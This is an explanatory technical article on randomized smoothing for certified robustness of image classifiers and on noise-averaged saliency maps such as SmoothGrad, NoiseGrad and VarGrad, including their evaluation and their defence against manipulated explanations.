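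A linear classifier attains the worst case, so no proof can guarantee a larger radius from pA and pB alone. For a linear f, the theorem gives the true distance to the boundary. A real network has a curved boundary, and its smoothed version may well be stable beyond R, but proving that takes more information about f.

The argument relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two inputs. Related arguments certify attribution maps, but a vote over retrained networks has no such overlap, so it has no radius of this kind.

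### Choosing sigma and the number of copies

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise destroys more of the image and lowers pA. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Papers usually report this trade-off as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a radius of at least r. Up to the small error rate α, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy against every attack of length r.

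A user should choose σ based on the radius within which predictions need to be stable, and use the same σ for all inputs. Choosing the σ that gives each input its largest radius invalidates the proof, which compares two Gaussians with the same σ.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Suppose all n copies vote for A. The best lower bound on pA is then α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) even if f gives the same label everywhere. For α = 0.001 the limits are:

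| Unanimous votes | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies raises the limit on the certified radius by less than the one before. If most images have radii far below the limit, extra copies mainly tighten the bound on pA, and 10,000 are usually enough. If many images reach the limit, increasing σ raises it with less computation than adding copies.

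### Why the base model needs noise training

Gaussian noise added to an image with d pixel values has a typical length of σ√d, so it is large in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) at σ = 0.5, the length is 28, about half the largest possible distance between two images of that size (55). The noisy copies therefore look nothing like the training photographs, and a network trained without noise cannot be expected to label them correctly.

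Lin, Mazumder and colleagues measured the effect of noise training at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). The standard procedure labelled 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without abstaining when the network had noise training, and 8.4% when it did not. The second figure is below the 10% expected from guessing because abstentions count as errors. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% with noise training and 0.4% without it.

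Noise training also smooths the network itself. Suppose the loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)². Expanding f(x + ε) in powers of ε and averaging over the noise gives, for one input variable,

(f − y)² + σ²(f′)² + σ²f″(f − y) + smaller terms.

The last of these terms roughly cancels over the data if the network's errors average to zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep gradients, a result Christopher Bishop published in 1995. The approximation is accurate for small σ, but it can only be rough when there is enough noise to obscure the image.

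SmoothAdv, which adversarially trains the smoothed classifier, does better than noise alone. In the comparison in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43.0% to 63.4%.

### Denoising before classification

Retraining a large network for every σ takes a lot of compute. In 2020 Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise step by step, as the denoiser. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

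The diffusion model runs only once per noisy copy, at the step whose noise level matches σ. It estimates the noise, and subtracting the estimate gives a cleaned image. If the true noise is σε and the estimate is σε̂, the cleaned image is x + σ(ε − ε̂), so the classifier receives the original plus the denoiser's error. Hedayatnia and colleagues confirmed on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images that this error grows with σ. To address it, they fine-tune the classifier. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it by one gradient step to make the cleaned image harder to classify, and train on the result.

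The certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, have risen a long way since 2019:

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on cleaned images | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

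The 2025 results come from only 100 ImageNet images, so each has a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 points. The gain over 2019 is much larger than that, but the lead of 1 to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain. The base classifiers also improved between 2019 and 2025. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56% certified accuracy at a radius of just 0.14 for a smoothed ResNet, an older type of image network.

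Accuracy still falls as σ rises. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.60, so the 2025 figures for r = 2 and r = 3 require the σ = 1 model. That model correctly classifies 68% of unattacked images, compared with 79% for the σ = 0.5 model.

Denoising is not always the better choice. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6%, 62.8%, 54.6% and 46.6% with denoising at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while SmoothAdv, which has no denoiser, certified 74.9%, 63.4%, 51.9% and 39.6%. Denoising also adds computation to every vote. On ImageNet, each of the 10,000 copies passes through a diffusion model with 552 million weights before it reaches a classifier with 87 million.

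### Cutting the number of model runs

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the 50,000 images of a standard ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. Certification is still slow on newer hardware because the networks have grown too. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per image for a vision transformer in 2026, and 9.8 seconds for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The copies are independent, so splitting them across many graphics cards shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

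The safest way to save time is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. An ordinary confidence bound is invalid if the user checks it repeatedly and stops when the result looks good enough, so stopping early requires a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, one such method cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and each input keeps its own guarantee.

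Larger reductions in computation weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a copy of the base classifier to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. On a separate set of images, they measure how much the predicted share of the top label exceeds the real share, then subtract a safety margin δ from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of what sampling achieves with up to 10,000 noisy copies of the image. After about 100,000 queries, the method has used less computation than sampling, even including training.

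The margin is valid with high probability for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, but an attacker's input is not drawn from that distribution. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier around x, while the system runs the trained copy, which is not guaranteed to be constant there.

Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly account for attacked inputs. They approve or reject each prediction with a test that takes little computation, such as whether the confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, the test approves an attack-flipped label at most 5% of the time. Only the clean originals have to resemble the calibration images. The guarantee is again an average, so the test can err much more often on one class or kind of input.

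At radius 0.14, their one-pass test certified 56% of ImageNet images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000 noisy copies of each image. Finding the label still takes 50 passes, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. Running the full procedure on images the test rejects raises the certified share to 72%, but takes an average of 829 passes per image.

Discarding some of the noisy copies before the vote invalidates the theorem's guarantee. Suppose a filter discards 80% of the copies and A wins 90% of the rest. A then has only 18% of all the copies, so the theorem does not guarantee the radius obtained by putting 0.9 into the formula. Cleaning or clipping every copy does not affect the guarantee, because that step is part of f. If copies are discarded, the count must still include them as votes for an extra label, "rejected".

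Another approach limits how quickly a network's score can change, instead of adding noise. If the score can change by at most K per unit of input change, a score that is m above the boundary stays above it for any input change smaller than m/K. This guarantee takes one pass through the network to compute and has no probability of error, but keeping K small restricts the architecture. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion weights and gained up to 8 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet over earlier ones. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' table, one of the earlier networks reached 35% at radius 0.14, compared with 56% for smoothing, though the two used different architectures.

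### Replacing the samples with a formula

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, train one network to output the Gaussian average directly. Bishop's result shows that noise acts like a gradient penalty, so they use a gradient penalty in place of noise. Starting from an accurate network, they train a new one to match its outputs while penalising steep gradients, and repeat this five times. Each round approximates a blur with variance σ²/5, so the five together approximate a blur with variance σ². The heat equation describes the same process in physics, where heat spreads out from hot spots.

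The match is only approximate because the derivation assumes that the data are spread evenly over the input space, and photographs are far from evenly spread. On CIFAR-10, training also took five times as long as it did for the original network.

In return, classifying a CIFAR-10 image on an ordinary processor took 0.005 seconds instead of 0.048. Certifying it took 13.6 seconds instead of 13.7, because certification still used 10,000 noisy copies and skipped only the small first batch. The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the retrained network, so it covers the one-pass answer only when the smoothed version gives the same answer.

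Campbell and colleagues also derived a bound that needs no sampling. If the averaged probabilities of the top two labels are v₁ and v₂, any change to the input that swaps the two labels has length at least σ√(π/2)(v₁ − v₂). This follows from the slope limit in the previous section. Each probability changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance, so the gap between them closes by at most 0.8/σ per unit. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.50, compared with 0.64 from the theorem. The bound can never exceed 1.25σ, and it requires v₁ and v₂ to be true Gaussian averages.

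On CIFAR-10, the retrained network had higher certified accuracy than the sampled ones at σ = 0.1. On ImageNet, they ran out of time and stopped training early, and the retrained network did worse than the sampled ones. The median length of the attack needed to fool it was 1.03, compared with 1.21 for ordinary randomized smoothing and 0.86 for an undefended network.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a calculation at test time. They run the clean image through the network once and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes. They treat that response as linear, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes approximately Gaussian noise in the class scores. The Laplace bridge formula then converts the scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes little compute, and the share in which A has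 the highest probability replaces the vote share.

The Laplace-bridge method takes 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, 10.8 instead of 123.5 on ImageNet, and 1.4 instead of 691 on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. Its certificates are harder to accept. At σ = 0.5, for networks trained without noise, the method gives the correct label a majority on 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while direct sampling does so on 8.4%. The theorem is about the votes that direct sampling counts, so the Laplace-bridge figure must measure something else.

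The linear step is probably the cause. It is accurate for small changes, but this noise is half as long as the largest possible distance between two images. The paper's error bound covers the conversion to a Dirichlet distribution and assumes that the scores vary little, while the confidence interval covers only the random draws from that distribution. Neither accounts for error in the linear approximation, so the radii are estimates rather than guarantees until direct sampling confirms them.

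### Other distance measures and larger images

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives a total length of (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, which exceeds the radius of 0.64 from the earlier example. A radius of 1.74 at σ = 0.5 requires pA to be at least 0.99975.

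Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that an L2 radius of r guarantees stability when all d pixel values change by up to r/√d. For a radius of 0.64 on CIFAR-10, that is about 3 brightness levels per value. A standard ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a level in each. The same radius does cover concentrated changes, such as altering a single value by half its full range. The guarantee can also fail to cover small rotations and shifts, which may look harmless but be large in L2 distance because they change many pixels at once.

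Cohen and colleagues reply that d does not appear in their formula and that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ with the same loss of content, and its radius is four times as large.

This works well for L2 changes but does not help with per-pixel limits. The larger image has 16 times as many values, so changing each by 8 levels also makes the total L2 change four times as long. At best, the guarantee per pixel value stays the same as resolution grows. Lin and colleagues likewise attribute the small radii they find for per-pixel changes to theoretical limits. If the expected attack is per-pixel, a method built for that distance is worth trying first.

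### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but that label may be wrong. In their example, a useless classifier ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75 everywhere. At σ = 0.5, every input still gets a certified radius of 0.34.

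Attacked inputs can also receive certificates. Suppose an attacker moves a photograph of a cat by a distance of 1.5, and the system labels the result "dog" with a radius of 0.64. The certificate is correct, since the original photograph lies outside that radius, but it does not show the user that the image was attacked. Researchers can count such cases as failures in published tests because they know the true labels, but a deployed system cannot. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable signal to act on.

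Publishing the radii may even help an attacker by showing which regions are not worth searching, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker can also aim for abstention instead of a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly shorter than R can make the top two labels almost equally likely. The system then abstains at a high rate, which is a failure for a service that has to answer every query.

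The main reply is that a certificate does protect against an attacker who can move the input only a known distance. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use, which is to choose a radius r, accept a prediction if its certified radius is at least r, and abstain otherwise. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the input by less than r, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same label. The attack therefore didn't change the prediction, even if nobody detected it. If a certified label is wrong, either the attacker moved the input by r or more, the system already misclassified the original, or sampling error made the certificate wrong.

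Cullen and colleagues accept this when the attacker respects the limit, but they doubt that real attackers will, since an attacker needs only one route that the certificate leaves open. They also consider two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other safeguards. The second is that today's users are experts who know the certificates' limits, and they answer that certificates will eventually reach people who don't.

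Their argument is strongest against presenting certificates as general protection. The mathematics is not in dispute, but the limit on δ, which may be realistic for a sensor with small, known errors, usually isn't realistic for a website where anyone can upload an image.

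## Averaging explanations over noise in the inputs or the weights

The noisy copies of an input that stabilise its predicted label can also stabilise the explanation of that label. SmoothGrad computes an input gradient for each copy and averages the gradients, instead of classifying the copies and counting votes.

### SmoothGrad step by step

Daniel Smilkov and four colleagues at Google introduced the method in *SmoothGrad*. If S is the score of one class, the averaged map at an image x is

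(1/n)(∇S(x + ε₁) + … + ∇S(x + εₙ)),

where each εᵢ is fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ. In practice:

1. Choose the class, usually the predicted one, and keep it fixed even for noisy copies that the network labels differently.
2. Set σ to 10–20% of the image's range, which is the difference between its largest and smallest pixel values.
3. Draw about 50 noisy copies and compute the gradient of S at each.
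4. Average the signed gradients.
5. For photographs, take absolute values. Then cap everything above the 99th percentile and display the map.

Without the cap, the map can come out almost entirely black, because a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest. Absolute values suit photographs because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one can give gradients of opposite sign. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign of the gradient is informative and worth keeping. Some methods also multiply the map by the pixel values, but if black is stored as 0, the result can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

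Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the published code squares each gradient before averaging by default, which produces a very different map. Users should therefore check which average the code computes.

Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye, since nobody knows the true map of a photograph. They inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. The best noise level varied from image to image, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. Reporting the top pixels requires more precision than looking at a heat map. A simple check is to compute two maps from separate batches of noise and increase n until their top pixels agree.

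### Two accounts of why it helps

Smilkov and colleagues think that gradients contain meaningless fluctuations, which averaging removes. As evidence, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image once and tracked the derivative with respect to one pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images look the same to a person, and the network labels every image on the line correctly, but the derivative fluctuates strongly. On this account, averaging over noise acts as the low-pass filter in the earlier ripple example.

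However, the recommended noise is at least ten times larger than 0.01. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that this much noise can push noisy copies of the input across the decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. They suggest that SmoothGrad also collects gradients from near the boundary, where the output is steepest.

Suppose a network gives a class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−10x)), so the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 1 the probability is 0.99995 and its gradient is 0.0005. Averaging the gradient over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 raises it to about 0.13. About 85% of that average comes from the 8% of noisy copies that are within 0.3 of the boundary.

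This effect requires an output that flattens away from the boundary, as probabilities do. Raw class scores may not flatten, so the boundary account should explain less when the map uses them. The two accounts also imply different noise levels, because filtering requires σ to be somewhat larger than the ripples, while the boundary account requires enough noise for some copies to change label.

Smilkov and colleagues do not rule out other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps but describes it as still uncertain whether the removed noise encodes real features of the network.

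### Stability and fidelity

Two networks trained on different samples from the same source can give very different saliency maps for the same image. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) studied how much SmoothGrad reduces this difference and how far it moves each map from the network's unsmoothed gradient.

Let Sal(S, x) be the map at input x for a network trained on a set S of n examples. The reference map at x is the average of Sal(S, x) over all training sets of that size and all the random choices made in training. Let ℓ(S, x) be the distance between Sal(S, x) and the reference map. Ye and Farnia then define two errors:

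- The stability error is the largest value of E[ℓ(S, x) − ℓ(S′, x)] over all inputs x and all pairs of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. The expectation E is over the randomness of training.
- The fidelity error is the largest value of E‖mean of Sal(S, x + z) − Sal(S, x)‖ over all S and x, where the mean is over normal noise z with standard deviation σ.

The first definition compares two maps by their distances from the reference map, so it can be zero for maps that lie equally far from the reference in opposite directions. The experiments avoid this problem by measuring the distance between the two maps directly.

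Theorem 5 bounds the stability error of the plain gradient. It assumes that the training loss changes by at most L per unit change in the weights, that the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit, and that training takes T steps with a step size of at most c/t at step t. With a = 1/(βc + 1), the stability error is at most

((1 + βc)/(n − 1)) × (2cL)ᵃ × T¹⁻ᵃ × Γ,

where Γ depends on the norms of the weight matrices, the largest input length and a.

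The proof compares two training runs that differ in one example. The runs stay identical until one draws that example, which happens by step t₀ with probability at most t₀/n. After that, the gap between the two sets of weights can grow by a factor of up to 1 + βc/t at each step t. Choosing t₀ to balance these two effects gives the bound. The proof then converts the gap between weights into a gap between maps, and the conversion rate enters the bound raised to the power a.

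For SmoothGrad, that rate is at most proportional to 1/σ, by the same identity that limits the slope of any averaged function. The bound in Theorem 6 is therefore the earlier bound multiplied by (s/σ)ᵃ, where s is a constant that depends on the weight matrices. The theorem applies to a slightly modified SmoothGrad, which rescales any noisy input that exceeds the length limit.

Ye and Farnia's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ. Their theorem gives a weaker factor, σ to the power −1/(βc + 1). Doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% if βc = 1, but by only 7% if βc = 9, where halving the bound takes about a thousand times as much noise. Their estimate of β grows with the depth of the network and the size of its weights, so the exponent may well be close to zero for deep networks.

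The smoothed bound is lower than the plain one only if σ is greater than s. When every weight matrix has norm 1, s is 1/(k − 1) for a network with k layers, or about 0.11 for ten layers. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* derives a similar threshold for small changes to the input. SmoothGrad's worst-case bound is lower than the plain gradient's only if σ is above this threshold, which is higher when the neighbourhood to be protected is larger.

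Ye and Farnia prove that the fidelity error is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values. This bound multiplies the typical length of the noise, σ√m, by Λ, which limits how much the map can change per unit of distance. √m is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a standard ImageNet image.

All of these results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that there is a trade-off. The bound on stability error can fall and the bound on fidelity error can rise without either error changing. The fidelity bound grows without limit as σ increases, but if the network's output is bounded, a very large σ shrinks the smoothed map towards zero, and the fidelity error levels off at the length of the unsmoothed map. The constant Λ also requires the gradient to change gradually, which it doesn't do at the kinks of a ReLU network, so the bound does not strictly cover the ResNets in the experiments.

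### How much more similar the maps become

The main evidence for the trade-off is experimental. Ye and Farnia trained two networks on disjoint parts of the training set and measured the average distance between their maps, because measuring the stability error as defined would require retraining a network many times with one example changed. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this distance fell steadily as σ rose, while the distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew.

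Part of the fall in the first distance may come from shorter maps. If smoothing cuts every gradient to a tenth of its length, the distance between any two maps also falls to a tenth, even if they point in unrelated directions. Overlap between top pixels does not depend on length, so it is better evidence. Ye and Farnia measured it on 512 ImageNet images, using 100 noisy copies per map and a σ of 15% of the pixel range. They divided the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 by the number in either. They also computed SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look. Each cell gives the score before and after smoothing:

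| Difference between the networks | Map | SSIM | Top-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Input gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training set | Integrated gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Training set | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Input gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and Swin-T) | Input gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
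| Architecture (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

The top-500 score rose in every comparison, though SSIM fell in two of them. A score of 0.061 means that two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means they share about 109. Two random selections would share about 5. Smoothing therefore nearly doubles the number of shared pixels, but almost four fifths of each network's top 500 pixels are still not in the other's top 500.

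Smoothing can also make a map less specific to the network it explains. In *SAM* (2020), as the number of noisy copies increased, the SmoothGrad map for an ordinary ResNet became increasingly similar to the map for a different prediction by another ResNet that was trained to resist adversarial inputs.

### Noise in the weights

For NoiseGrad, Bykov and colleagues multiply each weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They compute an explanation map for each of several such networks and average the maps. With σ = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 varies by about 0.1 and a weight of 0.01 by about 0.002. They regard the perturbed networks as crude samples from a tempered posterior, one that has been deliberately widened.

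Weights have no natural range as pixel values do, so the noise level σ needs a different rule. Bykov and colleagues increase σ until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. For example, a network with 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes is 80 points above chance, and 5% of that is 4 points, so they would choose the σ at which the perturbed networks average 86%.

FusionGrad sets the input noise to 10% of the range and then raises the weight noise until the two together cause the 5% loss. Bykov and colleagues recommend ten draws of each kind of noise, which gives 100 gradients if every noisy input goes through every noisy network. In an appendix example, NoiseGrad maps kept improving up to 25 draws.

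To test the maps, they needed images in which the relevant pixels are known. They pasted handwritten digits onto random CIFAR-10 photographs, so the background gives no information about the class, and trained a nine-layer ResNet on the result. They compared the methods on 256 test images, using absolute values of the maps:

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Maximum sensitivity | Sparseness |
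|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

Localisation is the share of top-ranked pixels inside a box around the digit. The box covers a quarter of the image, so a random map would score 0.25. Bykov and colleagues measured faithfulness by blacking out random sets of 32 pixels and correlating each set's total attribution with the drop in the class score. Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. A low value is best for maximum sensitivity and a high value for the other three.

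The clearest gain is in stability, where FusionGrad cuts maximum sensitivity to a fifth of its original value. SmoothGrad alone accounts for most of the gain in localisation. The gain in faithfulness, from 0.34 to 0.37, is small compared with the spread of about 0.15 across images. With 256 images, a difference of 0.03 in the mean can still be statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the map of any particular image has become more faithful. Averaging also spreads attribution over more pixels, so every averaged map is less sparse than the plain gradient.

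The 5% rule fits the images in the table partly because Bykov and colleagues based it in part on images of the same kind. They found that the ranking of digit pixels improved until accuracy had fallen by about 5% and then got worse. However, they report that NoiseGrad or FusionGrad also did better on most measures for ImageNet photographs. The rule fits the filter account as well as it fits their boundary account, since too much noise would eventually erase real features too.

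NoiseGrad also takes more computation than SmoothGrad because a network usually has more weights than its input has values. It did slightly worse on a sanity check that randomises the trained weights and measures how much the map changes. The maps from NoiseGrad and FusionGrad changed a little less than SmoothGrad's, so they depend slightly less on what the network learned.

### Do averaged maps find the pixels that matter?

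A map can be stable and attractive while highlighting pixels that carry little information. Hooker and colleagues designed a test for this, called remove and retrain:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the modified training images, five for each setting.
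4. Measure their accuracy on the modified test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map found the informative pixels.

The retraining is essential because without it, researchers would mistake the effect of unfamiliar-looking images for the effect of lost information. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

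These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels from Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds):

| How the removed pixels were chosen | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| At random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| By an edge detector | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 |
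| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

SmoothGrad did worse than both random selection and a single gradient. Networks retrained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were almost as accurate as before. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies, did far better than all the other methods. Squaring a single gradient without averaging was only slightly better than random, so both squaring and averaging are necessary for the gain.

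The sign of the gradient probably explains part of SmoothGrad's failure. Hooker and colleagues ranked its pixels by signed value, so the 10% that survived had the most negative gradients. These pixels may lie on the object as often as those with the most positive gradients. SmoothGrad maps for photographs usually show absolute values, which Bykov and colleagues also used when they found better localisation. The result in the table is therefore weak evidence against absolute-value maps.

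VarGrad's success is harder to reconcile with the original case for smoothing. Suppose four noisy copies of an image give one pixel gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3, and give another pixel a gradient of 1 every time. SmoothGrad scores the two pixels 0 and 1, VarGrad scores them 9 and 0, and SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 9 and 1. VarGrad uses only the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away, yet it is much better than SmoothGrad at finding informative pixels. At least for these networks, the size of the fluctuations carries some information, even if the sign at any one point is meaningless. Hooker and colleagues do not know why VarGrad works so well.

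The test has limits. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, which is why the test is repeated at several levels of removal. The retrained networks also differ from the network that produced the maps, so the test measures whether a map finds information in the data more than whether it describes one particular model. The shape of the blanked area may reveal the object to a retrained network, which would make a good map look worse. The experiments also used only 15 noisy copies per map.

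### Smoothing as a defence against manipulated explanations

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an attacker can disrupt a map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. In the paper's opening example, a barely visible change to a photograph turns its map into the words "this explanation was manipulated".

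The attack starts with an image x and a target map hᵗ. By gradient descent over a modified image x′, it minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation method and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output constant, and γ sets the balance between them. This requires the derivative of a gradient, and the second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists. The attack therefore replaces each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and tests the finished image on the original network.

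Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Four network architectures gave similar results.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" attributes unstable explanations to curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. The paper proves that, for a softplus network, the direction changes by at most βC times the length of the shortest path along the surface, where C depends on the weights. A smaller β makes the surface smoother and lowers this limit. But the path along a folded surface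 can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so the limit may be large even for images that look alike.

A proposed remedy is to compute the map with softplus in place of ReLU, using a β of about 1, and leave the deployed network unchanged. This is closely related to SmoothGrad. For a single unit ReLU(w·x), the gradient is either w or zero, depending on which side of the corner the input is on. Averaging the gradient over bell-shaped noise in the input replaces that jump with a gradual rise, which is exactly the gradient of softplus. The equality holds only for one layer, but the two methods also give similar-looking maps for deep networks.

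Lowering softplus's β or raising SmoothGrad's σ recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted them directly. The manipulated maps matched their targets less closely, although the changes to the images were at least as visible. The two defences were about equally robust, but softplus takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

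Softplus makes the explanation less faithful, because the map explains a network with different activation functions from the deployed one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* calls the distortion from explaining a substitute network an "explanation gap". Dombrowski and colleagues note that at small β, gradient maps start to resemble those of other explanation methods.

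In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Vlachos (2022) tested the quality and robustness of smoothed maps and found them better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. They reported that smoothing protects mainly against additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. Attacks that combine additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the maps.

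Another option is to train a network whose plain gradients are already stable. *SAM* found that adversarially trained classifiers have visibly structured gradients that change much less under random noise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training gives sparser and more stable saliency maps, but describes them as sometimes brittle. It therefore adds a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps during training. The resulting saliency map is a true gradient of the deployed network, so it avoids the loss of fidelity, but this approach requires retraining the network.

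### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

The defences above rest on experiments with known attacks. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee by turning the map into a set of yes-or-no decisions. Earlier methods certified a single score for a whole map, such as a lower bound on the overlap between top pixels, which doesn't show which pixels are reliable. The new method works as follows:

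1. Choose a share K, and define a pixel as important if its attribution is in the top K%.
2. Compute maps for 100 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.15, and mark the important pixels in each.
3. Certify a pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it would be important in more than 75% of all noisy copies. Certify it as unimportant if the same holds for the opposite answer.
4. Abstain on every other pixel.

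Each pixel's decision is then its own smoothed classifier, so the certificate from randomized smoothing applies. Changing the image by less than σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.10 cannot alter a certified decision. Certification only requires running the explanation method on noisy images, so it works for any kind of map.

As with certified labels, such a radius covers only changes that are slight or concentrated in a few pixels. An attack that shifts every value of an ImageNet image by 8 levels, like those of Ghorbani and colleagues, has a length of about 12, so robustness to manipulations that large still has to be tested by experiment.

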